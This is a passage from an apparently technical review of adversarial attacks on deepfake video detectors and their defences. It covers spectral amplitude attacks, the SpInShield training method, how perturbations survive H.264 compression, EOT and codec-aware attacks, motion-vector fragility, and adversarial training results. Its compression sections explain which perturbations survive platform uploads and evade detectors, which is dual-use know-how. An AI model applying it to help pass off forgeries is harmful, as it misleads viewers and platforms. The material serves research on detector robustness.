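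Amplitude noise hurt the detectors more than band masking did, while changing the pixels less than half as much. It also altered the frames' appearance and the estimated motion less, by the paper's other measures. The drops in performance therefore depend on which information changed as well as how much. Gu and colleagues don't claim that the changes are invisible, and their distortion measures are no substitute for asking people to watch the clips.

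Gu and colleagues ran each detector's preprocessing first and then altered the face crop just before it entered the network, which is an unusually favourable setup for an attacker. An uploader has to alter the video itself, save it in whole gray levels and let the platform compress it. Rounding alone would erase many changes of half a gray level, so these results measure the detectors' sensitivity but do not show whether an uploaded fake could exploit it.

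### Platforms and repeated compression

A second set of tests does start from encoded video. Gu and colleagues ran videos through four processing pipelines, none designed to fool a detector, before finding the faces.

| Pipeline | Nine detectors | SpInShield |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to YouTube and TikTok, then download | 73.7–83.1 | 89.9 |
| Resizing, denoising, frame-rate conversion and repeated encoding | 69.2–78.7 | 87.5 |
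| The same kind of chain with heavy compression and a temporary drop to 10 frames per second | 63.7–75.4 | 83.3 |
| YouTube, followed by compression in the style of WhatsApp | 66.8–76.3 | 84.4 |

SpInShield led in every pipeline by 7 to 9 points, compared with 19 to 24 under the spectral attacks. The smaller leads are the better guide to ordinary use.

The published detectors coped better with the pipelines than with amplitude noise, and all nine scored higher even after the heavy chain. This is puzzling because lossy compression normally changes pixels by more than half a gray level, and the heavy chain also temporarily discards more than half the frames. Part of the explanation may be that the detectors were trained on compressed video, which exposed them to codec losses, but had probably never been exposed to random changes to individual temporal frequencies. Because such small, random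 changes did so much harm, this result most needs to be reproduced by another team.

### How SpInShield trains

SpInShield is built on VideoMAE V2, a pretrained video transformer. During training, it compares each clean clip with an altered copy produced by a small network trained alongside the detector.

This learned adversary divides the face into an 8 by 8 grid. For each of the 64 patches, it reads the amplitude spectrum of the average brightness and chooses a gain for each frequency. With eight frequencies above zero, that makes 512 gains per clip. If Z_k is the Fourier coefficient of a pixel's signal at frequency k, the altered coefficient is

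Z′_k = S_k · Z_k, with S_k > 0 and S_0 = 1.

A Fourier coefficient is a complex number whose length gives the amplitude and whose angle gives the phase, so multiplying it by a positive number changes only the amplitude. Fixing S_0 at 1 preserves each pixel's average brightness. All pixels in a patch share the same gains, so the texture within the patch stays in place while its variation over time grows or shrinks. The last step clamps pixel values to the valid range, which can change the phase slightly.

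For each batch of clips, training first updates the adversary with the detector frozen, then updates the detector with the adversary frozen. The detector minimises

L_total = L_det + λ_sym · L_sym + λ_blind · L_blind,

where the two λ values set the weight of the added losses. L_det is the ordinary loss for telling real from fake. L_sym penalises differences between the predictions for the clean and altered clips. L_blind involves another small network, the discriminator, which tries to tell from the features whether a clip is clean or altered. Training pushes the features in the direction that makes this harder. If the discriminator can do no better than guess, the features carry no trace of the alteration that this discriminator can find, though a more powerful one might still find it.

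SpInShield discards both extra networks after training. It scores a video by averaging the scores of ten evenly spaced clips and applies no filtering at test time.

The table shows what happens when parts of the method are missing. The figures are averages over the four spectral attacks.

| Version | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Plain VideoMAE V2 | 57.8 |
| With random amplitude noise in training | 63.2 |
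| Fixed augmentation in place of the learned adversary | 78.4 |
| Without L_sym | 79.9 |
| Without L_blind | 81.5 |
| Complete SpInShield | 88.9 |

Using the learned adversary instead of fixed augmentation raises the score by about ten points, and each loss adds seven to nine. Showing a model random spectral noise, without any other change, helps far less. Gu and colleagues set the adversary's strength to the value at which the score on this same test peaks, so the complete model's score may be slightly inflated.

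On unaltered video from the six datasets, SpInShield averaged 93.3, which is 1.6 points above DFD-FCG. But the two detectors were within 0.3 points of each other on clean clips from two further collections, one of talking faces and one of forgeries in uncontrolled scenes with several people. Under spectral changes, SpInShield led by 19.1 points on the first collection and 17.7 on the second.

### Fixed filters and optimised attacks

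A filter with random settings can raise or lower a fake's score. An optimised attack uses the gradient to push each video towards the wrong label, so a defence that withstands many random filters may still fail against a filter optimised to defeat it.

Gu and colleagues therefore gave an adaptive white-box attacker full knowledge of each detector, including its preprocessing and, for SpInShield, its training method. For every video, the attacker searched for the amplitude changes that most increased the detector's loss, with penalties on large or abrupt changes across frequencies. SpInShield's average AUC fell to 66.0. The best of the nine published detectors, DFD-FCG, fell to 59.5, and the worst fell to 48.9, slightly below the 50 expected from guessing.

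The budget let these attacks scale an amplitude to between about 61% and 165% of its original value, so they could not remove a frequency. This range is slightly narrower than the one SpInShield was trained on, yet the detector still lost 27 points when an attacker chose the changes well. A larger budget might cause a larger drop.

The objective raises the loss for whatever label a video has. When applied to both real and fake videos, it combines framing (making real videos look fake) with evasion (making fakes look real), whereas someone posting a fake controls only the fake. Gu and colleagues report video-level AUC, so the results also don't give the share of fakes that would pass at a threshold with, say, 5% false alarms.

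Another test used PGD on the pixels themselves, a kind of attack that SpInShield never saw in training.

| Detector | No attack | 2 gray levels | 4 gray levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 91.7 | 67.3 | 57.1 |
| SpInShield | 93.3 | 79.2 | 65.0 |

Spectral training therefore gives some protection against ordinary perturbations. SpInShield's AUC is 11.9 points higher than DFD-FCG's at the smaller budget and 7.9 points higher at the larger one. But the attack may have been weak. A successful white-box attack on an undefended detector like DFD-FCG should make fakes score below real clips and drive the AUC far under 50, as Carlini and Farid's attack did against an image detector. DFD-FCG's AUC was still 57.1 at 4 gray levels, which suggests that a stronger attack than 20 steps of PGD would lower it much further. SpInShield's 65.0 is therefore best read as an upper limit on its AUC against stronger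 attacks at that budget.

### Shortcut or evidence of forgery

Gu and colleagues infer from the drops that current detectors have learned a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the label in the training data but doesn't reflect the forgery itself. They consider lost frames a possible source of the shortcut, but unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the fakes in a dataset had lost more frames than the real videos, the resulting jumps would add variation over time, and a detector could learn to count them. But when the team removed frames at random from 484 real videos, the power at each frequency rose by 2.4% to 5.9% on average, which is too even an increase to look like a narrow band. The vulnerability also appears in datasets made in other ways.

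The drops in AUC alone can't show that a detector relies on a shortcut. In the blink example, the forgery method caused the flicker, so the flicker is real evidence of forgery, and the detector fails because the notch filter removes it. AUC would fall in the same way if the flicker came from an irrelevant difference in how the dataset was prepared.

Some of the evidence appears to be real. According to *Reduced Spatial Dependency for More General Video-level Deepfake Detection* (2025), inconsistency over time is common to different forgery methods and may help a detector recognise new ones. *Beyond Spatial Frequency* tested this for amplitudes by training a simple classifier on three forgery methods from FaceForensics++ and testing it on the fourth. Amplitudes alone gave an average AUC of 92.3%, phases alone 55.3%, and both together 89.4%.

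But the four methods share the same source videos, so traces of how the dataset was made could carry over from one to another. The amplitudes did much worse on other datasets, where a version of PTFD that used only the frequency features scored 59.7% on two and 61.2% on a third. This is some of the best support for the shortcut explanation, and it comes from a paper that argues for using the amplitudes.

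Another argument is based on phase. When Gu and colleagues removed all amplitude information, leaving only phase, the nine detectors' scores fell by 25 to 30 points, to between 52.1 and 64.5, while SpInShield's fell from 93.3 to 79.6. The result is hard to interpret because a clip without its amplitudes no longer resembles video. If they were removed by making all the waves equally strong, for example, the flicker in the blink example would become as strong as the slowest part of the blink, and the blink would be barely recognisable. SpInShield was also better prepared for such input because it had been trained on altered amplitudes.

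The size of the drops also doesn't closely match how much each detector was designed to use amplitude. PTFD computes the spectrum explicitly, but it lost about 20 points under the four attacks, while the other eight detectors lost 17 to 26.

Retraining on smoothed video tested more directly whether the detectors had learned to rely on fast flicker, since smoothing the training videos over time should have reduced that reliance. It improved results under spectral attack by only 1.4 to 3.7 points for three published detectors and plain VideoMAE V2, and by 0.3 for SpInShield. Either the detectors rely mostly on slower variation, which smoothing preserves, or the amplitude changes harm them in some other way.

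SpInShield's results on clean video are the study's strongest support for the shortcut explanation. The full method raised the average AUC on unfamiliar datasets to 93.3, from 78.1 for a plain VideoMAE V2 trained under matched settings. If amplitudes were reliable evidence everywhere, discouraging the model from using them should have lowered this score. However, the AUC on FaceForensics++ itself also rose, from 86.9 to 99.6, although giving up a shortcut specific to that dataset should have lowered the score or left it unchanged. The plain model's 86.9 is also low for this dataset, where several older detectors exceed 99 according to *Beyond Spatial Frequency*, so some of the improvement may come from better training.

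SpInShield still averages 88.9 on the filtered clips, so the attacks can't have erased every sign of forgery. The published detectors had relied too heavily on cues that an attacker can weaken, whether spurious or real. A detector loses nothing by ignoring a spurious cue, but ignoring a real one makes it worse at catching the many fakes that nobody has filtered.

The dependence on amplitude is credible for these nine detectors because it recurs across six datasets and three architectures, though the evidence comes from one preprint whose team designed the attacks, the defence and the tests. These results can't establish the cause of the dependence. A useful test would be to train a new detector on only the part of the signal that the filters remove and run it on forgeries from other datasets. If it still told real from fake, the filters would have been removing genuine evidence. The study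 also concentrates on face swaps and re-animated faces, and Gu and colleagues leave open whether its explanation applies to fully generated video.

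## Why some attacks survive video compression

Gu and colleagues altered the face crop after decoding, but platforms re-encode uploaded fakes. The encoder saves space by discarding faint, fine detail. Most adversarial perturbations consist of such detail, so compression removes many of them. Whether a perturbation survives depends on its shape, how it changes over time, and what the attacker knows about the codec.

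### The steps of H.264

H.264 first converts the red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually keeps only one value per colour channel for each two-by-two block of pixels. A colour pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel averages out in this step, while a tint over a whole region survives. A pattern in the blue channel alone is especially likely to be lost, because blue contributes only about a tenth of the brightness.

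The encoder then divides the frame into blocks and predicts each one. In a key frame, or I frame, it predicts from pixels in the same frame. In a P frame it can also use an earlier frame, and in a B frame it can use both earlier and later ones. To predict from another frame, it searches that frame for a similar block and stores a motion vector, the offset to the match. It encodes only the residual, the difference between the block and its prediction. A key frame and the frames that depend on it form a group of pictures.

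A transform turns the residual into coefficients. Each coefficient measures how much of one fixed pattern the block contains, such as a uniform shift in brightness or a wave of a certain width. The last lossy stage is quantisation, in which the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies that number by the step size, so it recovers only multiples of the step size.

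### One block, worked through

The H.264 transform uses integer arithmetic on blocks of 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 pixels. For simplicity, this example uses a codec with an 8 by 8 block, a quantization step of 20, and an orthonormal transform, so the squared coefficients have the same sum as the squared pixel values. It also assumes that the encoder predicted the clean block perfectly, so the residual contains only the perturbation.

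If the attacker randomly adds or subtracts 4 at each of the block's 64 pixels, the squares of the changes add up to 64 × 16, or 1,024. That total is spread over 64 coefficients, so each has a typical size of √16, or 4. The encoder rounds every coefficient smaller than 10 to zero. On average, fewer than one coefficient in the block is larger than that, so almost none of the perturbation remains.

If the attacker instead adds 4 to every pixel, the squares again add up to 1,024, but all of it goes into the coefficient for uniform brightness, which becomes 64 × 4/8, or 32. The codec rounds this to 40, the nearest multiple of 20, and the decoder turns 40 into a shift of 5 gray levels at every pixel, which is stronger than the original perturbation.

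Rounding can also amplify much smaller changes. Suppose coefficients are rounded to the nearest multiple of 20, and the clean block has a uniform-brightness coefficient of 9.5, which rounds to 0. Raising eight of the 64 pixels by one gray level increases the coefficient to 10.5, which rounds to 20. After decoding, all 64 pixels are 2.5 gray levels brighter than without the attack.

Rounding can amplify small changes to coefficients, but this doesn't help an attacker who chooses coefficients blindly. If coefficients were rounded to multiples of 20 and their clean values were equally likely to fall anywhere between two multiples, a change of 1 would cross a rounding boundary once in 20 times and become a change of 20, so the average effect would still be 1. In practice, most residual coefficients are close to zero, and rounding removes small changes to them. To benefit from rounding, an attacker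 has to find the coefficients near a boundary, which requires a good idea of how the platform will encode the video.

A step of 20 is fairly strong compression. H.264 sets the step on a scale from 0 to 51, and the step doubles with every six points. It is 20 at a setting of 30 and about 9 at 23, the default quality of x264, a common H.264 encoder. These values are only typical, because the encoder varies the setting from frame to frame. With a step of 9 and plain rounding, about a quarter of the coefficients from the random ±4 pattern would survive. Real encoders round small values down more readily than plain rounding does, but default compression is still a weak filter against perturbations of this size.

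### How a change travels through a group of pictures

The encoder predicts from decoded frames, because the decoder will have only those. Any part of a perturbation that survives in one frame therefore becomes part of the prediction for the next. The table shows what happens to a uniform brightness shift in one block of a motionless scene over four frames, using the simplified codec. The step is 20 except for the key frame in the last row, where it is 8. Encoders commonly give key frames a finer step because other frames copy from them.

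| Shift added by the attacker | Coefficient that the codec stores | Shift after decoding |
|---|---|---|
| +4, +4, +4, +4 | 40, 0, 0, 0 | +5, +5, +5, +5 |
| +4, −4, +4, −4 | 40, −80, 80, −80 | +5, −5, +5, −5 |
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| +1, 0, 0, 0 (finer key frame) | 8, 0, 0, 0 | +1, +1, +1, +1 |

The constant shift adds almost no data to the file after the first frame, because each prediction already contains it. The alternating shift of 4 also survives, but the codec must store a large correction in every frame, which makes the file bigger. In the last row, the attacker altered only the key frame. Removing the shift from the second frame would require a coefficient of −8, which rounds to zero, so the shift stays until the next key frame.

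A steady perturbation should survive compression better than one that changes from frame to frame, because it can enter through a finely quantised key frame and the codec then copies it into later frames. This prediction from the mechanism fits the finding of Huang and colleagues that slowly varying patterns survive temporal smoothing, but none of the compression tests described below compares steady and changing perturbations at the same budget.

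### Compression also removes the detector's evidence

The third row of the table is the faint flicker from the blink example, spread over a whole block. The codec erases it in every frame, so the detector loses that sign of forgery. The codec may also erase the fine fluctuations around the eyes that *Beyond Spatial Frequency* describes, depending on their size and on the compression.

Compression can weaken an attack and also hide the fake that the attack was meant to hide. If a fake passes as real after compression, the perturbation may have survived, or the codec alone may have removed the evidence of forgery. To separate the two, an experiment has to compress the unattacked fakes as well. If a detector misses 19% of the unattacked fakes after compression and 74% of the attacked versions, at least 55% of the fakes pass because of the attack.

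Video processing can remove substantial evidence. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the heaviest processing chain lowered even SpInShield's AUC by ten points without any attack.

Mild compression changes AUC much less. Cakiroglu and colleagues downscaled 924 of CivicBench's real clips to 480 pixels and re-encoded them, and no detector's AUC changed by more than 0.05. They did not alter the generated clips, so the test mainly rules out the possibility that the detectors scored as they did because they had learned to recognise how the real clips were stored.

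### Optimising over expected transformations

An attacker who doesn't know exactly how the platform will process a video can look for a perturbation that works on average over many kinds of processing. If t is a transformation drawn at random from a set T, and F is the detector's probability that its input is real, the attack looks for the δ that maximises

the average of F(t(x + δ)) over t in T,

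with the usual budget. At each step it averages the gradient over several random transformations. This is the EOT method that Xiao and colleagues used to test AdvIT, now aimed at a platform's processing instead of a defence.

The codec itself is a poor choice for the set of transformations T. Its rounding step gives the same output over a range of inputs and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attackers therefore use smoother operations that remove similar information, such as blur. Computing the attack's gradient through a blur also blurs the gradient, so the perturbation loses fine detail that a codec would have discarded, and more of the perturbation budget goes into broad patches that survive compression.

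Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues applied this method to deepfake detection in *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020, first presented at a conference in 2021). Their set of transformations contained blur, added noise, small shifts, and shrinking followed by enlarging. They attacked two frame-level detectors, XceptionNet and MesoNet, frame by frame on 280 fake videos from FaceForensics++. To attack a 3D-convolutional detector that reads seven frames at a time, they used the gradient through the whole clip.

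The white-box attacker knew everything about the detector, including how it finds faces. The black-box attacker knew how the detector finds faces and could query it for scores. Hussain and colleagues saved the videos either uncompressed or as MJPEG, which compresses each frame separately as a JPEG. The table gives the share of frames, or of seven-frame clips for the 3D detector, that passed as real.

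| Detector and access | Plain attack, uncompressed | Plain attack, MJPEG | With averaging, uncompressed | With averaging, MJPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet, white-box | 99.9% | 58.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| XceptionNet, black-box | 94.7% | 63.7% | 96.2% | 83.9% |
| MesoNet, white-box | 98.2% | 92.7% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| MesoNet, black-box | 85.9% | 78.2% | 86.4% | 78.3% |
| 3D detector, white-box | 100% | 77.7% | 100% | 100% |
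| 3D detector, black-box | 88.0% | 24.4% | 88.2% | 51.0% |

Averaging over transformations accounts for only part of the improvement. On XceptionNet, the white-box attack with averaging also used larger perturbations. The largest pixel change in a frame was about 3.3 gray levels on average, compared with 1 for the plain attack. When Hussain and colleagues compared the two attacks at about 2 gray levels, 74.7% of frames still fooled the detector after compression without averaging, and 85.0% did with it. Doubling the perturbation raised the plain attack's success rate by about 16 percentage points, and averaging added another 10.

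MesoNet's figures are also high partly because its accuracy on these forgeries was only 77% to 90% before any attack, so some of the frames would have passed as real anyway. The 3D detector was more accurate before any attack, labelling 91.7% of fake clips correctly. Fooling it took larger perturbations, about 9 gray levels for the plain white-box attack, and compression undid most of the plain black-box attack. A black-box attacker estimates the gradient from random noise, which may fill the perturbation with fine detail that JPEG discards.

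MJPEG doesn't predict one frame from another, so these results are weak evidence of what happens inside a group of pictures. Hussain and colleagues tested H.264 only for the white-box attack with averaging. At a heavy compression setting of 40, 80.4% of the frames still got past XceptionNet and 90.5% got past MesoNet.

The perturbation probably doesn't account for all of the attack's success. A setting of 40 corresponds to a step of about 64, and in the simplified codec a perturbation of 3.3 gray levels can create a coefficient no larger than 8 × 3.3, or about 26. That is below the 32 needed to survive on its own, so the perturbation could only work by pushing coefficients that were already near a boundary across it. Compression this heavy also removes traces of forgery, and the test includes no unattacked fakes to show the effect of compression alone.

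The plain black-box attack needed an average of 985 queries per frame, and the version with averaging needed 2,153. For a ten-second video at 25 frames per second, that is about 246,000 and 538,000 queries. *Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the study, points out that an operator can prevent white-box attacks by keeping the model private and black-box attacks by limiting queries. Transfer attacks would still be possible, and the same kind of averaging helped those in tests by Neekhara and colleagues.

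### Attacking the codec and the classifier together

Some newer codecs are neural networks, so an attacker can use their gradients to include compression in the optimisation instead of imitating it with blur. Chang, Javaheripi and colleagues (2022) did this in *RoVISQ* for three codec designs that differ in how the frames in a group of pictures depend on one another.

Each decoded frame depends on the ones the codec decoded before it. The effect of a perturbation in the key frame therefore spreads through the group, and the attack follows the gradient back along the same path, much as an attack on a recurrent detector goes back through its memory. In simplified form, the attack maximises

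(the average of R_t + λ·D_t over the group) − β·L.

R_t is the number of bits the codec needs for frame t, and D_t is the error in the decoded frame. L is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label after decoding, minus the highest probability it assigns to any wrong label, so the classifier is wrong when L is negative. The constants λ and β set the balance between the goals. The main classification tests use a variant that raises the number of bits and is designed to keep picture quality unchanged.

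The classifiers recognise human actions and hand gestures, and the perturbation budget was 10 gray levels. When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and made a perturbation for each video, three classifiers mislabelled about 96% of UCF-101 videos after compression. Chang and colleagues also made reusable perturbations on one classifier and tested them on another. The next table shows the share of Jester gestures that SlowFast mislabelled in this test at four compression levels. GeoTrap and U3D are earlier attacks that do not account for compression.

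| Compression | GeoTrap | U3D | RoVISQ, computed on I3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 11.2% | 10.2% | 73.2% |
| Strong | 22.2% | 24.1% | 76.9% |
| Moderate | 38.9% | 37.0% | 78.7% |
| Weakest | 54.6% | 60.2% | 81.5% |

Compression removes most of the effect of the two earlier attacks but little of RoVISQ's. The comparison favours RoVISQ because it was the only attack designed to account for the compression. As a defence, compression, like frame shuffling, appears to work mainly against attackers who don't account for it.

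Chang and colleagues tested their reusable perturbations on H.264, but measured only picture quality and file size. The version designed to reduce quality lowered it by 3.19 decibels, compared with 1.31 for random noise. The version designed to inflate the file raised the bit rate by 65.2%, compared with 45.9% for random noise. Perturbations made for learned codecs therefore affect H.264 too, but these figures don't show whether a classifier would still be fooled after compression. Someone posting a deepfake also has little use for an attack that visibly spoils the video, and an unusually large file could attract attention.

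JPEG compression can weaken attacks, but it also removes information that classifiers use. When Chang and colleagues applied it to each frame before the learned codec, the success rate of attacks aiming for a specific wrong label fell from 92–93.2% to 74.8–80.1%. The three classifiers' accuracy on unattacked videos also fell, by 2.5 to 7.4 percentage points. A deepfake detector could lose more accuracy, because recognising a forgery depends more on fine detail than recognising an action does.

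### Re-encoding tests on CivicBench

Cakiroglu and colleagues tested the effect of uploads more directly by compressing every attacked clip that had fooled a detector with H.264. One test used x264's default quality. The other imitated a platform that shrinks the video to 360 pixels high, compresses it more strongly and enlarges it again. An evasion survives if the detector still classifies the fake as real after compression, and a framing survives if it still flags the real clip as fake.

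The table covers two detectors. STREAM reads the compressed data directly. Tau-Anchor, the team's own detector, averages features from individual frames and was trained on attacked clips.

| Attack | Survives default re-encoding | Survives the 360-pixel transcode |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion of STREAM | 74% | 45% |
| Framing by STREAM | 53% | 20% |
| Evasion of Tau-Anchor | 84% | 14% |

The default re-encoding alone also changed STREAM's label on 19% of the same fakes, so at least 55% of them passed because of the perturbation. For framing, re-encoding alone changed only 1% of labels, so the attack caused nearly all the framings that survived. Cakiroglu and colleagues report no such control for evasions after the transcode, so part of the 45% may be due to the transcode removing evidence.

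The 84% survival rate for attacks on Tau-Anchor counts only attacks that had succeeded before compression. At up to 4 gray levels, those were about a quarter of the flagged fakes that the team attacked, so roughly a fifth of Tau-Anchor's flagged fakes would get through an upload with default compression, compared with about three quarters of STREAM's. Evading Tau-Anchor also tends to take larger changes than the single gray level that defeats STREAM, and larger changes are more likely to survive rounding.

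A perturbation of one gray level can survive compression if it is uniform across a block. With a quantization step of 9, a uniform shift of one gray level gives a coefficient of 8, which rounds to 9, whereas a random pattern of the same size leaves almost no coefficients of its own. Square, one of the attacks on STREAM, adds the same change across square patches, so patches large enough to cover a block would survive. STREAM is also so sensitive that a small remnant of the perturbation may be enough for the attack to work.

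The transcode is harder to survive because shrinking the video averages neighbouring pixels before the encoder applies a coarser step. An attacker who expects the transcode can search for perturbations that still work after it. Cakiroglu and colleagues did this with the Square attack, passing each of 1,000 candidates through the transcode before scoring it. At 4 gray levels, the attack made STREAM flag 38% of real clips as fake. Against Tau-Anchor, it hid none of 34 fakes and caused no false alarms beyond the 5% of real clips that Tau-Anchor flagged after the transcode alone.

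That result for Tau-Anchor is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the search used only a thousand queries for a whole clip and no gradients. Hussain and colleagues needed more than twice as many queries for each frame. An attack like theirs, which averages gradients over shrunken and blurred versions of each frame, would be a harder test.

The setup also differs from a real upload. Cakiroglu and colleagues altered the 11 frames that the detectors use, spaced about an eighth of a second apart, and encoded only those frames. A platform encodes every frame of the video, and neighbouring frames resemble each other more closely than those 11 do. Unless an attacker also perturbed the frames in between, the encoder could predict an attacked frame from clean ones and round away part of the perturbation.

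### Why a codec without gradients does not protect a detector

Some detectors read the codec's motion vectors instead of the pixels. These vectors are fragile, and Cakiroglu and colleagues derive a bound on how fragile they are. Such a detector may still look safe, because an attacker can't compute a gradient through the search for the best match.

Let a block have n pixels with values a_i. For each possible offset d, let b_(i,d) be the pixel values of the matching block in the reference frame. The cost of the offset is the average difference,

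c_d = (1/n) · Σ |a_i − b_(i,d)|,

and the encoder picks the offset with the lowest cost. Let g be the gap between the lowest and second-lowest cost.

If the attacker changes every pixel in both frames by at most ε, each difference |a_i − b_(i,d)| changes by at most 2ε, and so does their average. In the worst case, the lowest average rises by 2ε and another candidate's falls by 2ε, which shrinks the gap between them by 4ε. The motion vector is therefore certain to stay the same if the original gap g is more than 4ε. If the attacker changes only the current frame, each average changes by at most ε, so g > 2ε is enough.

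Below those limits, the motion vector may or may not change. For example, a block might have four pixels, all at 100. If the best match has four pixels at 98, the average difference is 2. If the second-best has pixels at 102, 102, 102 and 103, the average difference is 2.25, so the gap is 0.25. Raising the block's pixels to 101 increases the first difference to 3 and lowers the second to 1.25. A change of one gray level has therefore changed the motion vector, which may now point somewhere quite different.

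The change has its full effect here because all four pixel values lie between those of the two candidates. In general, let q be the share of pixels whose values lie between the candidates' values and at least ε from the second-best candidate's. Moving those pixels by ε towards the second-best candidate raises the best candidate's cost by εq and lowers the second-best's by εq, so the motion vector switches to the second-best candidate whenever the gap g between the two costs is less than 2εq.

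Gaps this small are normal. In CivicBench the median gap was 0.34 gray levels in real clips and 0.15 in generated ones. With a budget of one gray level in both frames, the bound guarantees that the vector stays the same for only 10.9% of blocks in real clips and 4.8% in generated ones.

Many near ties are between neighbouring offsets, where a flip moves the vector by only one pixel. To exclude those, Cakiroglu and colleagues measured the gap between the chosen match and the best alternative at least two pixels away, on two general collections of real and generated video. Between 60% and 74% of blocks still had a gap below two gray levels, small enough that a change to the current frame might flip the vector.

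H.264 also compares blocks with images interpolated between whole pixels, which weakens the guarantee further. The interpolation filter has positive and negative weights whose absolute values add up to 1.625, or about 2.64 when the filter acts in both directions. A change of ε in the reference frame can therefore become 2.64ε in the interpolated block. The cost can then change by 3.64ε, so a vector is guaranteed not to change only if g exceeds 7.28ε.

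The bound shows that motion vectors can change, but not that an attacker can use them to control a detector's score. To test this, Cakiroglu and colleagues computed gradients through smooth approximations of the motion search, such as a network that estimates optical flow. They also ran gradient-free searches, in which they encoded each candidate with the real codec and checked only whether the score changed.

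Attacks at one gray level cut the share of CivicBench fakes flagged by STREAM-MV, a version of STREAM that reads only motion vectors, from 11.1% to 1.8%. They cut the share flagged by MV-MobileNet, another motion-vector detector, from 8.6% to 4.5%. On GenVidBench, a general collection of generated video, MV-MobileNet still flagged 71.1% of fakes at 4 gray levels. It flagged only 5.1% on a second collection, AIGVDBench, so the robustness didn't carry over. The GenVidBench result may also be partly due to the attacks' limits, since the stand-ins can't reproduce sudden flips and each search stopped after 1,000 queries.

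Re-encoding also changes a video's pixels, so it can change the motion vectors again and undo an attack that depended on them. Attacks made STREAM-MV, MV-MobileNet and ReStraV flag real clips as fake, but only 12% to 39% of these false detections remained after default re-encoding. Changes to motion vectors can't fully explain this result, because ReStraV uses frames rather than motion vectors.

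## Adversarial training for video: methods and results

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the training clips, keeps their correct labels and trains the detector on them, recomputing the attacks as the model changes. Compression and frame shuffling instead change the clip before the detector processes it, and an attacker who plans for them can often get around them. In 2020, Lo and Patel wrote that researchers considered adversarial training the most effective defence, particularly against white-box attacks. It takes a lot of computation on video, though, and the protection depends heavily on which attacks the developer trains against.

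### The objective and the cost of a training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training clips small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each clip's loss with the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget. For a clip of T frames, the objective is

min over θ of the average over training clips (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x_1 + δ_1, …, x_T + δ_T), y) ], with |δ_t(i)| ≤ ε.

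The inner maximum is a whole-clip attack, and the outer minimum is training. With a budget of 4 gray levels, a training step on one fake clip goes as follows:

1. The developer holds the weights fixed and adds a random change of up to 4 gray levels to every pixel value.
2. PGD takes, say, ten steps within the budget to make the clip look more real to the model.
3. The model scores the attacked clip, which still has the label "fake", and the optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the loss.
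4. The developer discards the perturbation and computes a new one the next time the clip comes up.

The last step matters because the weights have changed by then. Training on attacked clips prepared in advance would teach the model to resist attacks on an earlier version of itself.

Each PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Ten steps and the weight update take about eleven forward-backward passes per clip, compared with one in ordinary training, so a model that normally trains in two days would need about three weeks. Video training is already slow, since one pass over a 16-frame clip takes roughly as much computation as a pass over 16 images. Even with the extra computation, PGD may miss the true maximum, so the model may train against a somewhat weaker attacker than the formula describes.

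### One-step training and TRADES

Cutting the inner attack to a single step, as in FGSM, reduces the computation to two passes per clip. But one step finds the worst case only if the loss keeps rising up to the edge of the perturbation budget, and training can change the model so that the loss peaks earlier. Suppose the budget is 4 gray levels, and a clip's loss is 0.1 without an attack, 2.0 after a change of 2 gray levels in some direction, and 0.2 after a change of 4 in the same direction. The one-step attack goes straight to 4, where the loss is so low that training has almost nothing to correct. PGD takes smaller steps, stops near 2 gray levels and fools the model.

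Accuracy against FGSM then looks excellent, but accuracy against PGD can fall almost to zero, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Starting the attack from a random point and taking a step shorter than the budget makes this less likely, because the attack lands at many different distances from the original input. A developer who trains this way still has to test the model with a stronger attack.

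TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, changes the loss instead of the attack. It minimises

L(f(x), y) + η · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)),

where δ is the perturbation that most changes the model's output. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The first term asks for the right label on the clean clip. The second asks for the same answer after the attack, whether or not that answer is right. Raising η favours stability over clean accuracy.

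For a detector with two labels, Cakiroglu and colleagues derive how strongly the second term acts on the attacked clip's score. If p is the probability of "fake" before the attack and p′ the probability after it, the strength is η·|p − p′|. With η = 6, a fake clip whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.6 is pushed back towards its clean score with a strength of 1.8. If the score stays at 0.55, the strength is zero, even though the clip is only just classified correctly.

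### Early work on video classifiers

A model trained against one kind of attack may still fail against another. Lo and Patel studied this in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, using action classifiers and four attacks. PGD changed every pixel by up to 4 gray levels. The other three could change pixels by any amount, but only inside a 30 by 30 rectangle in each frame, along a border 10 pixels wide, or at 100 scattered pixels per frame.

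The MultiBN method modifies batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal features using averages and spreads learned in training. Clean and attacked clips produce features with different statistics, so one set of statistics fits neither well. MultiBN keeps separate sets for clean clips, PGD attacks and rectangle attacks, and shares the rest of the network among them. A smaller network estimates which kind of clip it has received and weights the three sets accordingly. Training includes no clips with altered borders or scattered pixels, so MultiBN relies on the smaller network to match them to the most similar set.

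The table gives accuracy on UCF-101 for one 3D-convolutional classifier. The last column is the share of videos that the model labels correctly both clean and under all four attacks.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Rectangle | Border | Scattered pixels | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| PGD only | 78.6% | 49.0% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 67.1% | 0.3% |
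| Rectangle only | 82.6% | 12.5% | 69.0% | 54.0% | 17.6% | 7.9% |
| Both, shared statistics | 68.9% | 38.1% | 51.4% | 18.5% | 49.6% | 17.3% |
| Both, TRADES | 82.3% | 29.0% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 42.2% | 1.9% |
| Both, MultiBN | 74.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% | 34.8% |

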